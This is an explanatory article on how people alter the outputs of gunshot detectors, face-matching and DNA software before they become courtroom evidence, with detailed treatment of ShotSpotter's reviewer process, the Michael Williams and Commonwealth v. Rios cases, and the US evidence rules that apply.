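# How Ambiguous Machine Alerts Become Courtroom Evidence and Who May Edit Them

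## From a machine's output to a court exhibit

Police and prosecutors in the United States use evidence from a growing number of machines, and three kinds appear repeatedly in court records. Gunshot detectors record loud noises across a neighborhood and flag the ones that resemble gunfire. Face-matching systems compare a photograph of an unknown person with a database of known faces. DNA software calculates how strongly a faint or mixed sample points to a particular person. All three produce uncertain output, which people often alter or filter before it reaches court. A reviewer may change a label, an analyst may rerun the calculation, or a detective may forward only one of twenty names.

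The exhibit at trial may be a one-page report with an address and a shot count. A juror cannot tell from the page how much the report differs from the *raw output*, meaning what the machine recorded or computed before any person acted on it. Reviewers are supposed to correct errors, for example by playing a recording and recognizing a backfiring truck. But an analyst who knows what the police hope to find is equally free to nudge the result toward it, and the two kinds of change can look alike on paper.

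### Six stages

All three tools take a case through roughly the same stages. A device makes a recording, software analyzes it, and a person reviews the result. Investigators then get a first notice, which is either an *alert* sent to police in real time or a *lead*, a name to look into. Later, someone writes a *forensic report* for investigators or a court, often based on a new examination of the data. Finally, a witness testifies.

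| Stage | Gunshot detector | Face matching | DNA software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Microphones capture a loud noise | A camera captures a face; the picture police submit is the *probe image* | A laboratory instrument measures the DNA in a sample |
| Computation | A label, such as gunfire or firework, and a location | A *candidate list*: similar faces, ranked by score | A *likelihood ratio*, a measure of how far the data favor one explanation over another |
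| Human review | A reviewer plays the audio and keeps or overrules the label | An officer or examiner compares the faces | An analyst checks the data and the result |
| Alert or lead | Alert to patrol officers | A name for the detective | Often none, sometimes a preliminary result |
| Later report | Location, time and number of shots | A lead sheet, or one line in a police report | Laboratory report with the statistic |
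| Testimony | Company employee or police officer | Detective, or an eyewitness who later picked the same face | Laboratory analyst |

The order of these steps is less fixed than it looks in a table. Much of the human judgment in DNA analysis comes before the software runs, when an analyst decides which signals are real and how many people left DNA in the sample. In a face-matching case, the jury may never learn about the search, because the detective puts the candidate's photograph in a lineup and the jurors hear only from the eyewitness who chose it.

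The forensic report can also come long after the alert. SoundThinking, the company that runs ShotSpotter, the best-known gunshot detector, advertises that alerts reach police in under sixty seconds, according to Max (2023), in *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method*. Max heads the forensic science division of the Cook County public defender's office in Illinois and argues that courts should keep ShotSpotter evidence out until its error rates are established. In the Pennsylvania case *Commonwealth v. Weeden*, the prosecution used a report made six months after the shooting, according to Mazzone (2025), in *When Technology Testifies*, a law student's survey in the Boston Bar Journal. Mazzone adds that a detailed ShotSpotter report combines the computer's work with a human expert's without distinguishing them, and that some copies carry a disclaimer that people have intervened but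 typically don't mark where.

### What each tool produces, and why it is uncertain

A gunshot detector can misidentify a noise or misjudge where it came from. The company mounts fifteen to twenty microphones per square mile, by Max's account, and the software picks out sounds that start loud and fade fast, which include firecrackers, nail guns and backfiring cars as well as gunfire. The software locates the source by *multilateration*, which converts differences in arrival time into differences in distance. Suppose microphones A and B stand 600 meters apart and someone fires between them, 200 meters from A and 400 from B. Sound covers about 340 meters a second, so it reaches B about 0.59 seconds after it reaches A, and the software converts that delay into 200 meters of extra distance. (On a real street, one pair of microphones narrows the location only to a curve, so the software needs at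 least a third to find a single point.) If a building blocks the direct path and B picks up only a reflection that has traveled 68 meters farther, the delay grows to 0.79 seconds and the computed point moves 34 meters toward A. Juan Aguilar, whose 2015 review Max quotes, put the usual error of such systems at about 10 to 25 meters and warned that without a line of sight to the shooter, the share of correct direction estimates can fall below 40 percent.

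A face-matching system reduces each face to a string of numbers, measures how close the probe image's string is to every string in the database, and returns a ranked list of the nearest faces with their scores. A score measures resemblance, not the probability that two pictures show the same person. A system that always returns its nearest faces will return some even when the person sought is not in the database. Larger databases also tend to contain more strangers who resemble the probe. If one stranger in 100,000 would score above a given cutoff, a search of ten million photographs should turn up about a hundred such strangers. Blur, poor light and a turned head all make the ranking worse, and performance varies between groups of people. Max cites federal tests of 189 algorithms, reported in 2019, in which many were significantly more accurate on white faces than on Black ones.

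DNA software produces a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the DNA data are if the named person contributed than if an unknown person did instead. The instrument shows a person's DNA as peaks at a set of standard locations on the genome, normally one or two at each. When three people have touched the same gun, their peaks overlap, peaks from someone who left little DNA may be missing, and the chemistry adds small false ones. The software weighs the possible explanations, computes a ratio for each location, and multiplies the ratios. If the data at one location are eight times more probable with the named person in the mixture, and the same holds at ten independent locations, the product is 8 to the tenth power, or about 1.07 billion. Because the ratios are multiplied, a changed judgment about a single peak can change the final figure substantially. The result also depends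 on assumptions, especially the number of people the analyst takes to be in the mixture. The odds that the named person left the DNA depend on the other evidence as well, so a ratio of a billion does not mean those odds are a billion to one.

### Five kinds of change

People can alter an output in five ways, and each one touches a different thing.

*Reclassification* replaces a machine's label with another and leaves the recording unchanged. In the events behind a San Francisco prosecution, *People v. Reed*, a ShotSpotter reviewer changed "possible gunshots" to "multiple gunshots", as Max reports from the trial testimony. Reviewers also reject the software's gunshot labels, and then police get no alert and may never learn of the original label.

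*Recalculation* means running the computation again on selected or corrected data to produce a new location, count or statistic. In the Massachusetts murder case *Commonwealth v. Rios*, the revised location put five shots at the address where police had found the body, instead of about two to three hundred yards away.

*Selection* means reporting one of several results without altering any of them. A detective selects when he or she forwards one face from a candidate list. A DNA analyst also selects by running a mixture twice, once assuming three contributors and once assuming four, and reporting only the larger likelihood ratio.

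*Editing the input* means altering the material before the machine processes it. An officer might brighten, crop or rotate a probe image, and an analyst might delete a peak from a DNA profile after judging it false. The software then works correctly, but on data that no longer exactly match what the camera or instrument recorded.

*Changing the software* means installing a new version, correcting a bug or moving a cutoff that applies to every case. Any of these can change a case's result without anyone editing its file. In Queensland, Australia, a "miscode" in DNA software produced wrong interpretations in at least sixty cases, according to a 2015 press report that Max cites.

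These kinds of change are easy to confuse because one often leads to another. An edited photograph is useless until someone runs a new search with it, so editing normally leads to a second computation. An analyst is editing the input if they alter the original recording or the copy that goes into the machine, and recalculating if they leave the recording whole and tell the software which measurements to use. The number of contributors to a DNA mixture is an assumption that an analyst enters for one case, so changing it is part of a recalculation. Setting a new cutoff for the whole laboratory is a change of software, and it puts past cases in doubt as well as future ones.

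### Four questions to ask of any change

The name of a change does not reveal whether to trust it. Four questions help with that.

1. Does the earlier version survive?
2. Who asked for the change?
3. What did that person, and whoever carried it out, know about the case?
4. Could another person repeat it?

Preserving the earlier version comes first because everything else depends on it. A defense lawyer who has both versions can at least compare the two locations and ask why they differ, but one who has only the later version may not know that an earlier one gave a different location.

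The request matters because it can introduce bias. A laboratory that reprocesses every sample under a written rule has no reason to favor one result. A detective who calls about one sample usually has a reason for calling. It may be a good one, such as a wrong clock or a better photograph, or it may be that the first result did not fit the detective's theory of the case.

Knowing the case facts is a subtler problem because it can bias even honest analysts. An analyst who has heard where the body lay will more easily see evidence for that spot and explain away evidence against it. The usual remedy is to withhold case facts until the analysis is complete, or at least to record what the analyst heard and when. Mazzone reports that the company's expert in *Rios* conceded "undocumented discussions" with police before settling the final location.

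To repeat the analysis, someone needs the data, the same version of the software and a stated reason for each choice. If a company keeps its method secret, outsiders can check little more than the exhibit's arithmetic. The four questions can't prove a change right or wrong. A change that fails all of them may still be correct, but the court then has only the analyst's word for it.

### Two invented hard cases

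Suppose five microphones record a shot. Four pick up the sound directly, and their arrival times are consistent with a single location. The fifth records only a reflection from a warehouse wall, 0.2 seconds late. When an analyst removes the fifth arrival time and reruns the computation, the estimated location moves thirty meters, from a back alley to a front porch.

If the audio file is intact and the analyst only told the software to ignore one arrival time, this is recalculation, even though a real sound has been left out. If she had cut the reflection out of the audio file, it would be editing the input followed by recalculation. The change may also involve reclassification: if the software had counted the reflection as a second shot, calling it an echo replaces that label and reduces the shot count from two to one. In a trial about whether one person fired or two, that could matter more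 than the thirty meters.

The analyst is right to remove the microphone, because multilateration assumes that sound traveled in a straight line, and the sound that reached this microphone did not. Her change still falls under the definitions. The same deletion could happen in two ways. In one, a written rule requires analysts to drop any microphone that disagrees with all the others by more than a tenth of a second. In the other, a detective has mentioned the porch, and she leaves out each microphone in turn until the dot on the map lands there. The final maps are identical, and the two cases differ only in what she knew and whether someone else could repeat the work, which can be established only if somebody wrote it down.

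An officer might run a face search, receive twenty candidates, and write in the case file that facial recognition identified the man ranked seventh. The full list is still on the server in its original order, but the prosecutor and the judge will read the file, which leaves out the other nineteen candidates. For those readers, the officer has made a selection. The officer has also reclassified the result, because the system returned a *candidate* with a score, and "identified" is a much stronger label.

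Suppose the officer passed over the first six men because two were in prison that night, one was dead, and three were the wrong age. Choosing the seventh man is then sensible, but the choice rests on facts that don't appear in the search result. Suppose instead that an informant had already named the seventh man. The prosecution could then present the tip and the match as separate pieces of evidence against him, even though the officer chose the match because of the tip. A colleague who looked at the same twenty faces without the tip might have chosen the man ranked second, or nobody. In both cases, attaching the whole list and stating who chose the seventh face and why would fix the problem with little effort.

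### The legal terms

Several rules of American law are relevant to such changes. The *Federal Rules of Evidence* govern federal trials, and states have their own rules, many modeled on the federal ones.

*Discovery* here means the prosecution's duty to hand material to the defense before trial. The main federal provision is Rule 16 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. As reproduced on the reference site CustomsMobile, it lets defendants, on request, inspect and copy the results or reports of any scientific test. The government must have the item, its lawyer must know of it or be able to learn of it with due diligence, and the item must either be material to the defense or be something the government plans to use in its case. The possession requirement limits what defendants can get when a private company holds the audio and the code. A separate duty of written disclosure covers expert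 witnesses. The Supreme Court's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure* (2022) revised that duty, effective December 1, 2022.

The *duty to disclose favorable evidence*, known as the *Brady* duty after the Supreme Court's 1963 decision in *Brady v. Maryland*, requires prosecutors to turn over evidence that helps the accused if it is material. Evidence is material, roughly, if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the outcome. Unlike Rule 16, the duty applies even if the defense makes no request, and it extends to what the police on the case know. A first label of "firework" could qualify, as could an early DNA run with a much smaller ratio or a stranger who ranked above the defendant on a candidate list. In practice, the duty is hard to enforce when the overwritten version is gone or the prosecutor never knew it existed.

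*Hearsay* is a statement made outside the current trial that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. Courts exclude it unless an exception applies, such as the one for routine business records, because the opponent cannot cross-examine the speaker. Rule 801 defines a statement as "a person's" assertion, and no person asserts a microphone's time stamp. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the judges and lawyers who draft changes to the federal rules, thinks the hearsay rule probably does not apply to AI output, since nobody can cross-examine a process. An analyst's note that the third sound was an echo can be hearsay, because a person asserted it. The rule is therefore difficult to apply to a report that mixes machine output with an analyst's notes.

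The *right of confrontation* in the Sixth Amendment belongs only to criminal defendants and lets them cross-examine the people whose accusing statements the prosecution uses at trial. Since the Supreme Court decided *Crawford v. Washington* in 2004, it has covered "testimonial" statements, mostly those whose main purpose was to establish facts for a prosecution rather than to help in an ongoing emergency. It overlaps with the hearsay rule, but legislators and rule-makers cannot add exceptions to it as they can to that rule. A sixty-second alert to patrol cars fits the emergency description well. A report that someone prepared months later fits it badly, although the Pennsylvania Supreme Court in *Weeden* allowed one in without the analyst's testimony.

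*Authentication* is a modest requirement. Under Rule 901, the party offering an item must produce enough evidence for a jury to find that the item is what the party claims it is, such as a recording from a particular microphone on a particular night. An authentic recording can still be useless, and a genuine company forensic report can contain the wrong address. The rules blur this distinction between authenticity and accuracy, because one way to authenticate a system's output is to show that the system produces an accurate result. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay on the Texas Law Review's site, discusses the complaint that this provision confuses authentication with reliability.

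The *reliability test* is the judge's check that technical evidence is sound enough for a jury. Rule 702 lets an expert testify only if the party calling the expert shows that four things are more likely true than not: that the expertise will help the jury, that the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, that reliable methods produced it, and that the expert applied them reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court directed judges to consider, among other things, whether anyone has tested the method and how often it errs. That calls for *validation*, which means testing a method on samples whose true answer is known. Some states keep the older test from *Frye v. United States* (1923), which requires that the relevant scientific community generally accept the method. Validating the software is not enough to meet Rule 702's last condition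 if an analyst then dropped one microphone or chose one run out of three, because that choice is part of applying the method to the case.

Rule 702 covers expert witnesses, but a machine's output can be presented in court without one. The Advisory Committee gives the example of a person who presents a facial recognition result but merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, also argues that no evidence rule directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT named the defendant as the culprit, according to his paper's abstract in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026). The Committee has drafted a new Rule 707 for such cases, but in May 2026 it held the draft back for further study.

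## Gunshot alerts: how a sound is relabeled

Software first labels a sound as a gunshot or something else, and a person then makes the final decision, usually in under a minute. That reviewer may reject a gunshot label or add one the software did not give. SoundThinking, called ShotSpotter until 2023, presents this review as a check on the software. Defense lawyers object that nobody outside the company has tested how often its reviewers are right.

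### From microphone to patrol car

According to SoundThinking's *Overview of Community Privacy Protections* (2026), the system sends a short audio clip onward only after at least three sensors have detected and located a sharp, sudden sound. One program computes the location from when the sound reached each sensor. A second program, the *classifier*, labels the sound, for example as a gunshot, firecracker or helicopter, and gives a percentage for its confidence in the label.

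The classifier can discard a sound, but it cannot send an alert. SoundThinking's *The ACLU Was Wrong About ShotSpotter Technology* describes it as a filter that removes obvious non-gunshots so that reviewers have more time for other sounds. A reviewer plays recordings from several sensors, looks at their *waveforms* (graphs of sound pressure over time) and checks which sensors detected the sound. Until June 2022, the reviewer also saw the classifier's confidence figure. In response to an Associated Press (AP) story, SoundThinking said this figure did not determine whether the reviewer published an alert or dismissed the sound.

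The time and location appear on police screens only if the reviewer publishes the alert. In the complaint that led to *ShotSpotter Inc. v. VICE Media, LLC* (Delaware Superior Court, 2022), the company said the whole sequence takes 45 to 60 seconds. The reviewer has less time than that, because the total includes the software's work. According to ShotSpotter (2021), analysts spend about eight hours on average on a later forensic report.

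### The reviewers' instructions

Local police and 911 dispatchers judged the sounds until 2011, when ShotSpotter added its own reviewers. Outsiders knew little about how those reviewers made decisions until a 19-page operations document was released from a protective order in a Chicago court case. The company had argued for more than a year that the document was a trade secret. The fullest account of the document is the Associated Press article *ShotSpotter Document Reveals Key Human Role in Gunshot Tech*, from January 2023.

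David Valdez, a former police officer who supervised one of the review centers, wrote the document in 2021. His reviewers were to consider whether a sound had the cadence of gunfire, whether its waveform looked like "a sideways Christmas tree" (presumably tall at the start and tapering off), and whether there was "100% certainty of gunfire in reviewer's mind." Compelling enough audio could override everything else. Robert Maher, a gunshot acoustics specialist at Montana State University who read the document for the AP, said that some recordings are obviously gunshots and others are just a "ping, ping, ping" that listeners can talk themselves into hearing as gunfire.

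Under a passage headed "Adopting a New York State of Mind", reviewers had to choose between gunfire and non-gunfire, because the New York Police Department (NYPD) had asked the company to stop posting sounds as "probable gunfire". Patrol officers may well prefer a plain answer, but a sound that the reviewer thought 60 percent likely to be a shot now reaches the police, and later the prosecutor, with the same label as one the reviewer was certain about. Taken literally, the certainty criterion should push doubtful sounds toward dismissal, but experts who spoke to the AP feared that hurried reviewers would lean toward calling a sound a gunshot. That would be understandable, since dismissing a real shooting can leave a victim lying in the street.

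The NYPD's wording varies. An undated policy uses "confirmed gunfire event data", while the corresponding passage in NYPD (2026) uses "possible gunfire event data".

Max found that job advertisements for reviewers asked for customer service skills and a year's work experience, "preferably in a call center". He contrasts their two to six weeks of on-the-job mentoring with the one to two years that fingerprint examiners train. Paul Greene, the company's most frequent expert witness, testified in 2013 that it likes to hire former soldiers and police officers, as well as musicians for their listening skills. According to the company's account in the trade magazine SDM, reviewers get up to six weeks of classroom and simulation training, then are tested, certified and constantly monitored. The scores from those tests would be good evidence of how reliable the reviewers are. SoundThinking has told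 the AP that its other training materials are confidential.

### How often reviewers overrule the classifier

In 2021 the company told the AP that its reviewers agreed with the classifier more than 90 percent of the time. That seems to conflict with a figure Max cites, that reviewers rejected 648,332 of 691,392 sounds in Chicago, or 94 percent, over eleven months of that year. He concludes that either the classifier is highly inaccurate or the reviewers are making its results worse.

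The two figures conflict only if the classifier had labeled the rejected sounds gunfire, since a reviewer who dismisses a sound labeled a firework is agreeing with that label. Max, citing a letter to a Chicago City Council committee, says the rejected sounds had been classified as gunfire. If he is right, the company's 90 percent figure cannot hold for Chicago. If the letter's figure includes every sound that reached a reviewer, both figures could be true. A table listing each sound's machine label beside the reviewer's decision would show which is the case.

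Even a correct agreement rate would show little about the alerts police receive. Suppose the classifier labels 100 sounds as gunfire and 900 as noise, and reviewers change 90 of the 1,000 labels, for an agreement rate of 91 percent. If they change all 90 from noise to gunfire, police receive 190 alerts, nearly half of which the software had labeled as noise. If they change all 90 from gunfire to noise, police receive ten alerts, all of which the software had labeled as gunfire. The company published 291,726 alerts in 2021, and its agreement rate does not show how many began with a different label.

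Agreement between the reviewers and the software also counts for less when reviewers can see the software's answer, as they could until June 2022. The company said it stopped showing them the confidence figure so that they would prioritize more useful signs. It did not answer when the AP asked whether the 90 percent figure still held.

### The Michael Williams case

The operations document became public because of a murder prosecution in Chicago that began with a changed label. On the night of May 31, 2020, during the unrest that followed the police killing of George Floyd, Michael Williams drove to a gas station on the South Side for cigarettes and found it wrecked. On the way home he gave a lift to Safarian Herring, a 25-year-old he had seen around the neighborhood. Williams told police that a second car pulled up beside his at an intersection and that a man in its front passenger seat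 fired, missing him and hitting Herring. Williams ran a red light and drove Herring to a hospital, where Herring died two days later.

ShotSpotter's sensors picked up a loud noise. The classifier labeled it a firecracker with 98 percent confidence, and a reviewer changed the label to gunshot, according to *How AI-powered tech landed man in jail with scant evidence*, an August 2021 AP investigation by Burke, Mendoza and colleagues. The company's description of its filter doesn't explain why a sound with that label and confidence reached a reviewer.

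Police made no arrests that night. On August 28 they arrested Williams, who was in his sixties, and prosecutors charged him with first-degree murder on the theory that he had shot Herring inside the car. Prosecutors had a silent security video of his car and another running a red light. The other car's windows seemed to be up, so prosecutors concluded that the shot hadn't come from its passenger seat. They also had the recorded bang. They had no gun and no eyewitness, and the police report gave no motive.

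The AP wrote that the ShotSpotter material "anchored" the prosecution's theory. SoundThinking (2026) replies that the arrest report never mentioned an alert, and the company has also noted that nobody asked it for a forensic report until February 2021. Both accounts can be true, because evidence that played no part in an arrest can still support a prosecution.

The reviewer's change may well have been correct. Williams himself said someone fired a gun at an intersection there, so the classifier was probably wrong despite its 98 percent confidence, unless the sensors picked up a firecracker and missed the shot. The alert could not show who fired or from which car. A gunshot at the intersection fits Williams's story at least as well as the prosecutors'. The company warned in its contract with the Chicago police that the system could not be relied on in most cases to detect shots inside vehicles,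 so the detection was, if anything, weak evidence against the theory that Williams had fired inside his own car.

A judge dismissed the case on July 23, 2021, at the request of prosecutors, who said they had insufficient evidence. Williams had spent about eleven months in jail, where he caught COVID-19 twice and developed a tremor that kept him from holding a spoon. Accounts differ on why prosecutors dropped the case. Max, Williams's lawyer, notes that the dismissal came two months after he subpoenaed the company's correspondence with prosecutors, and he says prosecutors never told him about the system's limits inside cars. SoundThinking says it took the unprecedented step of contacting prosecutors to tell them that the acoustic evidence did not support their theory. It declined to tell the AP when it did so. The AP also found material in the company's forensic report suggesting that the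 system did work inside cars.

In July 2022 Williams sued the city, alleging that police had misused unreliable technology and failed to pursue other leads, the Associated Press reported. He did not sue SoundThinking. The suit ended in early 2026 with a $500,000 payment, according to WTTW News' *A Chicago Man Was Charged With Murder Based on a ShotSpotter Alert*. The city had made a formal *offer of judgment*, which a plaintiff in federal court can accept before trial, so the result was not strictly a settlement, though people commonly call it one. A judge approved it without the City Council vote that a settlement of that size needs. The judgment includes no finding that Williams's claims were valid or that the city was responsible, so neither the criminal case nor the civil one produced a ruling on the relabeling.

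### A mile away, or the same intersection?

The case became famous because of an accusation about the alert's location. On July 26, 2021, VICE reported that months after the alert a company analyst had "changed the alert's coordinates" to a place near where a camera had recorded Williams's car. Three weeks later, the AP reported that an engineer had changed the reported address to the street where Williams was driving, about a mile away. Readers could easily conclude that the company had moved the shot to fit the suspect.

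The alert from May 31, 2020 and the forensic report from February 8, 2021 each give a street address, a map, and a latitude and longitude. The address changed from 5700 South Lake Shore Drive, near the Museum of Science and Industry, to South Stony Island Avenue. But the maps and coordinates in both documents point to the same intersection, South Stony Island Avenue and East 63rd Street, on the edge of Jackson Park. The company says the alert carried the park's official address, which is about a mile from that corner, because the coordinates fell inside the park.

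The AP added this to its story in March 2022. ShotSpotter's *Motion for Leave to File Surreply* (2022), filed in its defamation suit against VICE, lists similar corrections by the Daily Mail, the Register and others. It also includes a reply from VICE's lawyer, who said that the address had changed and that the difference between an address and coordinates did not alter the gist of the reporting. The judge dismissed the suit in June 2022. SoundThinking quotes him as writing that "sloppy reporting does not establish recklessness", so the dismissal was not a finding that the story was accurate. VICE later added an editor's note accepting that the company had not moved the gunfire by a mile and had named the same intersection both times.

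The documents favor the company on the central question, which is whether it corrected a park's address or moved a gunshot to where a suspect was. A smaller criticism still holds, because the first alert gave an address a mile from the noise, and an officer relying on the address alone would have driven to the wrong place. The dispute could be resolved only because both versions still existed and people could compare them. None of the corrections affected the change from firecracker to gunshot, which the company says its reviewer made within a minute.

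### What the accuracy figures measure

ShotSpotter's best-known figure, 97 percent accuracy, is based on customer feedback for 2019 and 2020, according to the company's 2021 statement. A 2022 audit by Edgeworth Analytics, a firm the company hired, put overall accuracy at 97.59 percent and false positives at 0.41 percent. According to Max, the auditors tabulated the possible errors that clients had raised and the company's conclusion about each, so an alert that nobody complained about counted as correct.

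Clients rarely ask the company to reclassify a sound. In answer to Max's subpoena, it listed only 27 such notices from Chicago in 2020. VICE put the city's volume at about 21,000 alerts a year. Even if all 27 notices concerned false alarms, they would be about 0.13 percent of the alerts, but that figure mostly reflects how often police file notices rather than how accurate the alerts are.

The method is even worse at counting missed shots. In its reply to a critical New York audit, SoundThinking (2024) cites a 2018 police report finding that 75 to 80 percent of shots-fired incidents in the city go unreported to 911. The company offers this as a reason to buy sensors, but it is also a reason to doubt the 97 percent figure, because police who never learn of a shooting cannot complain that the sensors missed it.

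City officials have instead measured alerts by what officers found when they arrived. Chicago's inspector general reported in 2021 that officers found no evidence of a gun crime at 37,274 of 41,830 alerts, or 89 percent. The MacArthur Justice Center, whose lawyers represented Williams in his civil suit, also arrived at 89 percent over 21 months, but the two counts cover overlapping periods in the same city, so neither independently confirms the other. A 2022 report by the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, an advocacy group, cites a starker set of the inspector general's numbers: 50,176 alerts, 244 arrests and 152 recovered guns. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, from June 2024, examined sample months. In June 2023, officers responded to 940 alerts. They could not confirm a shooting at 82 percent and judged 5 percent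 unfounded, leaving about 13 percent confirmed.

An alert is unconfirmed when officers find no evidence for or against gunfire. A revolver keeps its casings, a shooter can pick them up or fire from a moving car, and a casing in wet grass at night is easy to miss. Neighbors who heard the shot may not want to talk. From the New York figures alone, the share of alerts that were real gunfire could be anywhere from 13 percent, if every unconfirmed alert was a mistake, to 95 percent, if none was. People who quote the 82 or 89 percent as a false alarm rate are wrong, and Max, a severe critic of the system, says the Chicago figure doesn't translate into one.

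An assumption about how often officers find evidence at real shootings narrows the range. If they find it at half of them, a 13 percent confirmation rate implies that about 26 percent of alerts were real. If they find it at one in five, the share rises to 65 percent. For Chicago's alerts to have been 97 percent correct, officers must have found evidence at only about one real shooting in nine. That isn't impossible, but Max points out that the three gun models most common in Chicago crimes are semi-automatic pistols, which eject a casing with every shot. No published count shows how often officers find evidence at real shootings, so the size of the false alarm problem is unknown. False alarms do occur, though, and Greene himself testified in 2013 that the system gives false positives "from time to time".

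Tests with known sounds avoid this difficulty, but there have been few of them. *Field Evaluation of the ShotSpotter Gunshot Location System* (Mazerolle, Frank and colleagues, 2000) reports on a 1997 trial in Redwood City, California, that used live gunfire. A customer acceptance test followed in 2006. Both predate the company's reviewers, so neither tested the process that relabeled the sound in the Williams case. The company's own live-fire study, from 2021, measured how many real shots the system detected on a quiet autumn night, in open parking lots and playing fields with an unusually dense set of microphones. According to Max, none of the three measured how often other noises are mistaken for gunfire, which is the error that matters most to a defendant.

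Such a test is feasible. Agencies independent of the manufacturer ran one in Hampton and Newport News, Virginia, on a rival system called SECURES. They set off fireworks as well as guns, so they could estimate the rates of both missed gunshots and false alerts. They warned that police dispatch records could not be used to judge accuracy, and that results from the two cities would not apply to others. A comparable test of ShotSpotter would also need to include its reviewers, without telling them that a test was under way.

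SoundThinking (2023) guarantees by contract that it will detect 90 percent of "detectable" outdoor gunfire and locate it to within 25 meters. The guarantee covers missed and misplaced shots but sets no limit on false alarms, and the word "detectable" lets the company leave out shots that buildings muffled.

Newer studies mostly evaluate whether the system is worth its price. University of Michigan (2026), a policy brief that cites a 2026 causal study of Detroit's system, argues that the city should spend the money on preventing violence. Police there credit ShotSpotter with 278 guns seized and 78 arrests in 2025, according to The Detroit News' *Detroit police will request bids to replace ShotSpotter tech*, but those totals mean little without the number of alerts. Chicago switched its system off in September 2024. Homicides then fell about 32 percent over most of 2025 in the police beats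 that had had sensors, but fatal shootings fell 32.7 percent across the whole city that year, so the drop in those beats is weak evidence about the effect of the shutoff. None of these figures can show whether a particular sound was a gunshot.

Chicago may soon buy a replacement anyway. WTTW News' *New Survey Finds Support for Gunshot Detection System* (2026) reports that a majority of those polled also worried about unjustified arrests and about officers wasting time on false reports. On November 18, 2026, the City Council gave the chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*). The city's specification calls for alerts within 60 seconds and 95 percent accuracy. Almost any system will meet that accuracy requirement if Chicago checks it against complaints from its own police, as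 was done for the 97 percent figure.

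## Gunshot reports: how location and shot count are revised

In the Williams case, the reported intersection stayed the same and only the street address changed. In other prosecutions, a company analyst has moved the reported location or raised the number of shots days after the event, after hearing from the police. Such a revision can be sound, because echoes do cause software errors and an analyst with more time and more audio can often catch them. But a mistaken revision comes out of the same procedure and looks just as precise.

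### Locating a shot from arrival times

Nobody knows the moment the gun went off, so multilateration works with differences in arrival time. If the gun was d₁ meters from one sensor and d₂ meters from another, and the bang reached them at times t₁ and t₂, then

d₂ − d₁ = c × (t₂ − t₁)

where c is the speed of sound. The curve that each pair of sensors yields is a hyperbola, and the computed location is the point where several of them cross. Calhoun, Dunson and colleagues (2021), in *Precision and accuracy of acoustic gunshot location in an urban environment*, all of them ShotSpotter engineers, calculate c from the air temperature T in degrees Celsius:

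c = 20.03 × √(T + 273.15)

Sound travels through air at about 343 meters per second at 20 degrees Celsius and 331 at freezing. At least three sensors are needed to locate a gunshot on a flat map. Three can leave two possible points, and a fourth removes the ambiguity.

The equation holds only if the sound traveled in a nearly straight line. Suppose four sensors stand 500 meters north, south, east and west of a gun. At 20°C, the bang should reach each of them after 1.46 seconds. But a building blocks the path to the eastern sensor, which picks up only an echo, half a second late. Sound covers about 170 meters in half a second, so the gun appears to be 170 meters farther from that sensor than it really was. The point that best fits all four times is roughly 80 meters west of the gun, and even there the fit is off by more than a tenth of a second at every sensor. If an analyst drops the eastern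 sensor, the other three times fit the gun's true location exactly.

The arrival times from any three of these sensors fit some location exactly. If the analyst had dropped the western sensor and kept the echo, the remaining three would have given a point about 215 meters west of the gun. Dropping the northern or southern sensor instead would have given a point about 120 meters off. Four sensors are enough to show that one arrival time is wrong, but not which one. With a fifth sensor 500 meters away in another direction, only the set of four that excludes the echo fits a single location.

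ShotSpotter's software automates this reasoning. It searches for the largest set of sounds whose arrival times are consistent with a single source, allowing each a mismatch of up to 40 milliseconds, in which sound travels about 14 meters. Echoes usually fail the test because they reach each sensor by a different route. Calhoun and colleagues write that the method works best when at least two more sensors than the minimum detect the shot, or five on a flat map. They published the sets of sounds the software chose in their tests, but not the selection routines.

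### The summary and the forensic report

SoundThinking's *The Value of ShotSpotter Doesn't End at the Crime Scene* (2025) describes two kinds of document the company sells about a shooting. The *Investigative Lead Summary* is machine-generated and immediately available to officers in the ShotSpotter app. It gives the date, time and approximate location, with links to the audio. A reviewer decided whether to publish the alert, so the summary's label isn't purely the machine's. For the *Detailed Forensic Report*, a company expert re-examines the data and audio to determine the location, timing and rhythm of the shots. This report usually takes two to three weeks, or 24 to 48 hours when an officer was involved in the shooting.

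The audio an expert can examine depends on how soon investigators request a forensic report. According to Calhoun and colleagues, the arrival times and other measurements stay in a database, but each sensor kept its audio for only 30 hours. If investigators made the request within 24 hours, staff could retrieve up to eight seconds of sound from the participating sensors. Otherwise the company had only the two-second clips it had already collected from the two nearest sensors for the classifier. An analyst needs the longer audio to verify that the software grouped the right sounds together, so a late request weakens the main check on the location.

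### *Commonwealth v. Rios*

At about 2:30 a.m. on March 24, 2015, someone shot and killed Kenneth Lopez in an alley on Dwight Street in Springfield, Massachusetts. A resident found his body shortly after ten the next morning. *Commonwealth v. Lee Manuel Rios*, a May 2025 opinion from the state's highest court published on FindLaw, describes what followed. The police department's ShotSpotter administrator searched for activations near the scene and found one that fit. The system had recorded five shots in about two seconds, starting at 2:32:52 a.m., and placed them two to three hundred yards from the body.

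The system could overwrite its data 72 hours after an activation, so the administrator asked the company for a forensic report on March 27. The 72 hours had run out at 2:32 that morning, and the opinion does not give the hour of the request. Enough data survived for Ronald Cayabyab, a company employee, to send a report on March 31. (Under the 30-hour limit that Calhoun and colleagues describe, the sensors would have lost their audio about an hour and a half before anyone found the body.)

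Cayabyab's report placed the same five shots at the address where Lopez had been lying. He testified that he had manually removed echoes that were distorting the location, and that such distortion was "common". A move of this size is physically plausible. In the four-sensor example, a single echo put the shot 215 meters (about 235 yards) off when the analyst trusted the wrong three sensors.

Lee Manuel Rios, whom police had arrested for the murder, tried to find out how Cayabyab had made the revision. A judge ordered prosecutors to turn over the microphone locations, the year's maintenance history and the service contracts, but the company refused to share the calculations and algorithms behind the revision. On cross-examination, Cayabyab agreed that his report never mentioned the echoes. He also agreed with defense counsel that he had selected some of the data by hand and reprocessed it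 in a way he would not disclose.

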